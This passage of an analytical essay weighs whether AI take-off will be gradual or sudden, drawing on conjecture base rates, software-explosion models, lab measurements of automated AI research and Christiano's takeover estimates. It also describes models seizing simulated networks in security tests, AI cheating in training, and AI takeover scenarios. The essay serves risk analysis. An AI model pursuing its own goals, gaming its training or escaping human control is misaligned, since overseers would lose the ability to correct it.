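Other ways of counting give different answers. At the pace of the best earlier year, 32 problems would have taken eight years, so the jump would be only seven and a half years. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* finds that notable conjectures have had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them remain open a century after someone proposes them. At that rate, 100 open problems would fall to 68 in 100 × log₂(100 ÷ 68) years, or about 56 years.

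| Earlier rate | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| Best single year (four problems) | 7.5 years |
| Average from 1992 to 2025 | At least 34 years |
| Half-life of 100 years | About 55 years |
| Average from 1992 to 2025, counting each result as a separate step | About 1 year per result |

The last row matters because AI Impacts looked for a single new record, such as one very large ship, while the 32 results came from several systems over six months. Counted one at a time, each result is worth about 1.1 years of progress at the old average rate, and none is a jump, but the growth rate seems to have suddenly become about seventy times as high. The results look like a jump only if they are grouped into a single six-month block.

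The choice of problems matters just as much. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or about 67 a year, though someone had solved a few of them years earlier without Bloom knowing. If another 32 problems on this list had been solved in six months, the rate would have stayed about the same, with no jump.

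An open problem is also an all-or-nothing test, since a proof with one gap that nobody can fill leaves the problem open. A model whose reasoning improves steadily could therefore solve hardly any famous problems for years and then many at once, like the AI with 50 steps to complete. A large stock of unsolved problems makes this jump larger. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 of them and released results on 372 in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and that the results included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important.

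Weaker results came first, as gradualists would expect. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had previously used swarms of 10,000 AI agents, whereas the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing time each. But mathematicians had only months after the weaker results to get used to the idea. djbinder compares their shock to that of Go players after AlphaGo.

Easy counterexamples made up 21 per cent of OpenAI's results, so AI was not just searching for those. According to djbinder, they made up a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

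### When a smooth gain crosses a threshold

Computer security is the clearest example of how a gradual gain can have a sudden effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI can take over simulated company networks without help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken over that network.

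The success rate on the hardest network rose from zero to 100 per cent within one company's series of models, but skill need not have risen as sharply. A network attack is a long series of steps, so, as in the 50-step example, a moderate improvement at each step can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the companies' safeguards were off, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start.

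Gradualists can point out that models compromised the smaller network almost eight months before the institute reported on the harder one, which gave defenders a warning. But a company that had watched only the hardest test would have seen no sign of trouble until the models could pass it every time. The median cost of success with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, and a threshold like this is more dangerous when many attackers could afford to use a model to cross it.

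### The revenue test

Christiano expected weaker systems to earn a great deal before anyone built a superintelligence, and the strongest systems to come from a crowded, well-funded industry. This is roughly what has happened. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that the rate had risen to about $50 billion. The most capable models come from a few very rich companies rather than a small, unnoticed project.

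How much this supports gradualism depends on how likely it was under the sudden view. Suppose someone in 2018 thought the two views equally likely, and put the chance of AI earning tens of billions of dollars before take-off at 80 per cent if gradualism was right and 30 per cent if the sudden view was right. They should now give gradualism a probability of 73 per cent. But Yudkowsky allowed for impressive products before the end. If such revenues had a 60 per cent chance under his view, the probability of gradualism rises to only 57 per cent. The evidence counts much more heavily against the version of the sudden view in which a cheap, obscure project overtakes everybody.

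World economic growth does not yet show whether take-off will be fast or slow by Christiano's definition. Revenue of $50 billion is about 0.04 per cent of world output, and the world economy is nowhere near doubling in four years. If AI research accelerated sharply in 2027, world output could still double within one year without first doubling over four, and the take-off would be fast by his definition despite that revenue.

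People who expect a fast take-off can also reply that they were forecasting what happens after AI takes over AI research. Until then, people decide what to try next, and Yudkowsky never claimed that human researchers would produce a leap every year.

Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano called for a pause and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI could take over within six to twelve months. This is consistent with gradualism, because progress that keeps accelerating can reach superintelligence within months without a jump.

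## AI that builds AI: whether a feedback loop overrides the precedents

The main reason to think that past technologies are a poor guide to AI is that AI could do the research that improves it. People did the research that improved the ships, bridges and explosives in AI Impacts' records, and building a bigger ship didn't produce more naval engineers. If AI takes over AI research, each improvement could add to the number and skill of the researchers looking for the next one. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, according to GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

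Human history contains one loop of this kind. More people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming or medicine keep more people alive. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Companies would have no similar reason to run fewer copies of a useful AI, and they can start a new copy in minutes, while a child takes twenty years to raise.

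A feedback loop mainly affects how long a take-off lasts. It need not cause a discontinuity, because AI can improve faster every month without a single large jump. The low base rate of sudden jumps could therefore hold for AI even if the whole take-off lasted only a year.

### How strong the loop has to be

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the case in which AI can do all AI research but the supply of chips stays the same. Software could improve much faster than chips because it needs no factories. This is a reply to sceptics' common objection that AI couldn't get better chips quickly enough for an explosion.

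Better software lets the same chips do more research, but ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson measure the balance between these effects with r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Software quality is roughly how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips.

Suppose r is 0.8. One doubling of software quality then needs 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, doublings of cumulative effort, so each round of research has to be 2^1.25, or about 2.38, times as large as the last. But the software is now twice as good, so the same chips get through research twice as fast, and the round takes 2.38 ÷ 2, or 1.19, times as long. Progress continues, but each doubling takes about 19 per cent longer than the one before. If r is 1.2, each round is only 1.78 times as large as the last, and each doubling takes about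 11 per cent less time. In general:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

An r of 1 is therefore the threshold, like a k of 1 in Fermi's pile. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | About 4,500 years |
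| 0.8 | 1.19 times | About 6 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | About 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | Under 8 months |

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several areas of AI and computer science with how fast the number of researchers had grown. If software quality doubles every ten months and research effort every twelve, for example, r is 1.2. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above 1. In that case, the first AI able to do all AI research could lead to dramatically better AI within months on the same chips. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. As the table shows, that range includes both an explosion within a year and a loop that practically stops.

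### Whether the curve reaches infinity

With an r of 1.2, infinitely many doublings in this example would take a little over 27 months, after which software would be infinitely good. Ord isn't sure anybody in the field believes this would literally happen. People who use such curves expect them to hold for a while and then fail, as exponential curves do when a growing population runs out of food.

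Ord's main objection is that the usual equation leaves out some kinds of growth. It makes the rate of improvement proportional to ability raised to some power, p:

rate of improvement = k × Aᵖ

Here A is the AI's ability and k is a constant. (Ord writes the power p as r, which is different from Eth and Davidson's r.) Growth is exponential when p is 1. When p is higher, A has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it reaches infinity at a definite date, as in Roodman's curve for world output. Anyone who uses this equation will therefore conclude that growth faster than exponential always leads to an asymptote.

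That conclusion comes from the choice of equation. If the rate of improvement is instead A × ln A, an ability of 10 would grow to about 520 after one year, about 25 million after two and more than 10²⁰ after three, but it would not become infinite at any date. Ord checks any such equation for an asymptote by adding up the time needed for every small gain in ability, from the present level to infinity. The curve has an asymptote only if the total is finite.

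He also points to the generation time, the time AI needs to produce its successor. If the generation time is fixed, ability can't become infinite by any particular date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. Such an asymptote requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

Suppose each generation of AI is twice as good as the last, the first takes six months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into twelve months. But if no generation can take less than a month, the first three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. The AI would then be only 16 times as good as at the start after twelve months, but about 65,000 times as good after two years. The one-month minimum prevents infinite improvement in a finite time, but people would still have very little time to respond.

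### More researchers or better ones

Models like Eth and Davidson's treat better AI as a larger workforce. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to become cleverer.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, thinks the simplification hides a weakness, because if quantity could always replace quality, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he therefore separates two kinds of progress: capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

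A software explosion needs both the capability and the efficiency of AI to improve quickly. If AI can do half of all research tasks and has unlimited computing power, people will concentrate on the other half. Given Tadepalli's figure for how easily one task can substitute for another, total research can then rise only about sixfold. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Without gains in efficiency, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of 1,000 more can't do more work than 2,000 researchers, even if its AI can do every task.

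Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, comparable to Eth and Davidson's r, and both have to exceed 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability, based on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. The 95 per cent intervals are very wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. By Eth and Davidson's formula, the central estimate for efficiency would make each doubling only about 4 per cent shorter than the last. At the low end of the efficiency interval, each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last, and at the high end it would take about a third less time.

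A figure so close to 50 per cent is little help in predicting what will happen, but Tadepalli's work does identify the rate of progress in efficiency as what people most need to measure. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ about tenfold.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is just enough. Tadepalli's central estimates are far higher, although the two built their models differently. Naam argues that laboratories need exponentially growing resources to keep progress steady. If so, progress could slow once the supply of chips stopped growing, even with AI doing all the research.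 He still expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

### Experiments, training time and chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run at once. A thousand automated researchers sharing enough computers for ten would spend much of their time waiting or choosing which experiments to give up. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help, but nobody knows how much.

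This obstacle also makes r harder to estimate. Laboratories gained computing power as well as staff while software was improving quickly. If much of the improvement came from the extra experiments this computing power allowed, a method that credits it all to researchers will make r look higher than it would be with a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli's estimates don't settle this, because his model counts the computing power that runs automated researchers but not what they need for experiments and training.

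Training a new generation of AI can take months, which limits how short the generation time can become. Eth and Davidson reply that algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and could keep doing so. That could plausibly shorten training, but a company whose training becomes ten times as efficient can't get the full benefit in both speed and capability. It could finish a 90-day run in nine days, or spend the 90 days on a much stronger model. If it always chooses the stronger model, the generation time never shrinks, and there is no asymptote. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, don't require a full training run.

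More chips would ease both shortages, but designing and making them takes time. Tadepalli assumes a fixed supply because he thinks chips are unlikely to become part of the feedback loop over the short periods that worry people. A take-off that depended on better chips would therefore be slower than one based on software, though it could also go further.

### Tasks that resist automation

AI has improved fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If research needs the judgement that open-ended tasks require, people will remain the bottleneck even when AI writes all the code.

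Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research is easier to check than it looks. He notes that developers training a language model to predict text test it on writing it hasn't seen, and a lower error shows directly that this stage of training has improved. For broader ability, he suggests measuring how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or testing whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

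One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a good measure is most of the work, because an AI can learn to raise its score without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. She also thought Patel had skipped over how to produce the right training data. Patel answered with a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in this stage of training than better designs did. Most of the better data came from improved methods of filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in other fields.

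This is a good answer for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It is less convincing for skills such as managing a project or choosing a research question, where there may be no large store of examples and no quick test. Patel's tests would also show whether an AI has become cleverer, but not whether it would do what people want when nobody can check.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions the assumption that AI able to do all AI research would soon be superintelligent at everything else. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Reed writes that AI companies used to look for general intelligence but now concentrate on coding and AI research.

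Patel replies that narrow advances in AI often turn out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems. Patel accepts that GPT-6 is still uneven and says it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. Even so, it is better than GPT-3 at almost everything.

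He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so AI would have to improve at about six times its average pace over that period. This is a much larger acceleration than anyone has yet measured at an AI company.

### Institutions as a bottleneck

Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI transforms society. Even if AI discovers drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials still take years, though they ask whether better institutions could shorten them. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal without becoming anything like a separate species.

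The argument from slow adoption is strong for AI's effects on medicine, law or the economy. It is weaker for the feedback loop itself, because an AI company that automates its own research doesn't need patients, a regulator's approval or new habits among its customers. It already has the computers, the staff and a strong reason to change how they work. A take-off could therefore be fast inside a few companies while hospitals and courts changed slowly. Slow adoption would limit the harm from systems that people have to choose to use, but not from a system that broke into computers.

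### What the laboratories have measured

The best-known sign that the loop has started is Anthropic's report in August 2026, recounted by GovAI, that AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Employees of both companies helped write GovAI's paper, and both have commercial reasons to present their AI as capable.

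AI can do a large share of the work without greatly speeding it up. If AI did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would be finished in 74 per cent of the original time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely, or smaller, if AI mostly does tasks that people would not otherwise have done.

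METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, is better evidence because it measured how fast the company's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks examining test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. Its central estimate, that the pace had doubled, was less certain because different analyses of the test results gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When the team included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

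METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This counts against Naam's claim, six weeks earlier, that there were no signs of acceleration, though most of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. The evidence doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, because people still did much of Anthropic's research and the company kept adding computing power.

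In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold gives people time to prepare only if they can tell when a model has crossed it.

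Google DeepMind's evidence suggests the opposite. According to Decrypt, the company reported no significant speed-up in October, and its internal index of ability had been rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment in the organisation.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its gains. He may have been describing something that happened after the October report, or speaking more loosely. Both accounts could also be true. Naam suggests that laboratories may need better AI just to keep up their existing pace as ideas become harder to find. If so, AI could be responsible for much of DeepMind's progress without making it faster than before.

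### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers took the loop seriously before most of this evidence appeared. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

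The company researchers may know more about their unreleased systems, but they also work for organisations that gain from high expectations. The sample also isn't representative. The interviewers found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers that used phrases such as "intelligence explosion". People who think the idea is silly are less likely to have written about it or accepted the invitation.

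In arguing for a gradual take-off, Christiano expected companies to sell each useful version of AI, so that the world would feel the effects of weaker systems first. Of the 20 participants in the study who gave a clear opinion on whether companies would release AI able to speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it for themselves and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing power, used internally, might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. But another said that companies need products to show investors because they have to keep raising money.

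Companies can do both by selling a weaker model and keeping the stronger one. Revenue would then still rise before a take-off, but customers would learn less about how capable the best systems were.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano, long the leading gradualist, is now among the people most worried about the next few years. Shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he opened the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he means AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the American military.

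In an interview, Christiano gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of a takeover in that time at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Together, these figures imply that such a system, if it existed, would have about a three in ten chance of taking over within the year. He put the chance of a takeover within three years near 50 per cent if the laboratories fail to act (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*).

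These are personal judgements, not derived from any base rate or model. They are consistent with his gradualism, since he had argued against a great leap from an ordinary world to superintelligence but not against a rapid final stage.

Smooth progress can also leave less and less time for corrections. Suppose r is 1.2, the first doubling takes three months, and researchers always need three months to find and fix a fault. At first, AI becomes twice as good in that time. After six doublings, or about 14 months, the next doubling takes six weeks. The best systems then become more than four times as good while researchers work on a fix, and the fix may no longer work on them.

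Progress that is smooth inside a company may also look sudden from outside. If a company releases a model every six months and its AI becomes twice as capable every month, each release will be 64 times as capable as the last. Ord warns that such large steps between releases could remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does.

In 2022 Christiano expected that AI able to double the pace of AI research would also greatly speed up safety research. Anthropic may now have reached that doubling, so whether he was right matters more now. Ord, however, thinks the loop would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. There is good reason to fear this, because developers can quickly test whether a new method makes AI better at mathematics or programming, but have no equally clear test of whether a very capable AI has the aims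 they intended. AI trained on tasks that are easy to check may therefore improve at building its successors sooner than at making them safe.

Christiano told Patel that fixing the ways AI cheats in training, and grading its work better, should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion, when people would have the least time to check its answer.

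A slower take-off would leave time for more corrections, but it wouldn't remove this danger. Noah Smith, an economics blogger who published Naam's essay, doubts that AI safety should depend so much on whether an intelligence explosion is near. In his introduction to the essay, he wrote that AI would probably soon be far better than people at most things even without one. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) suggests that people may be having the wrong discussion.

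Christiano argues that, while they still have time, the laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and American laboratories would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong.
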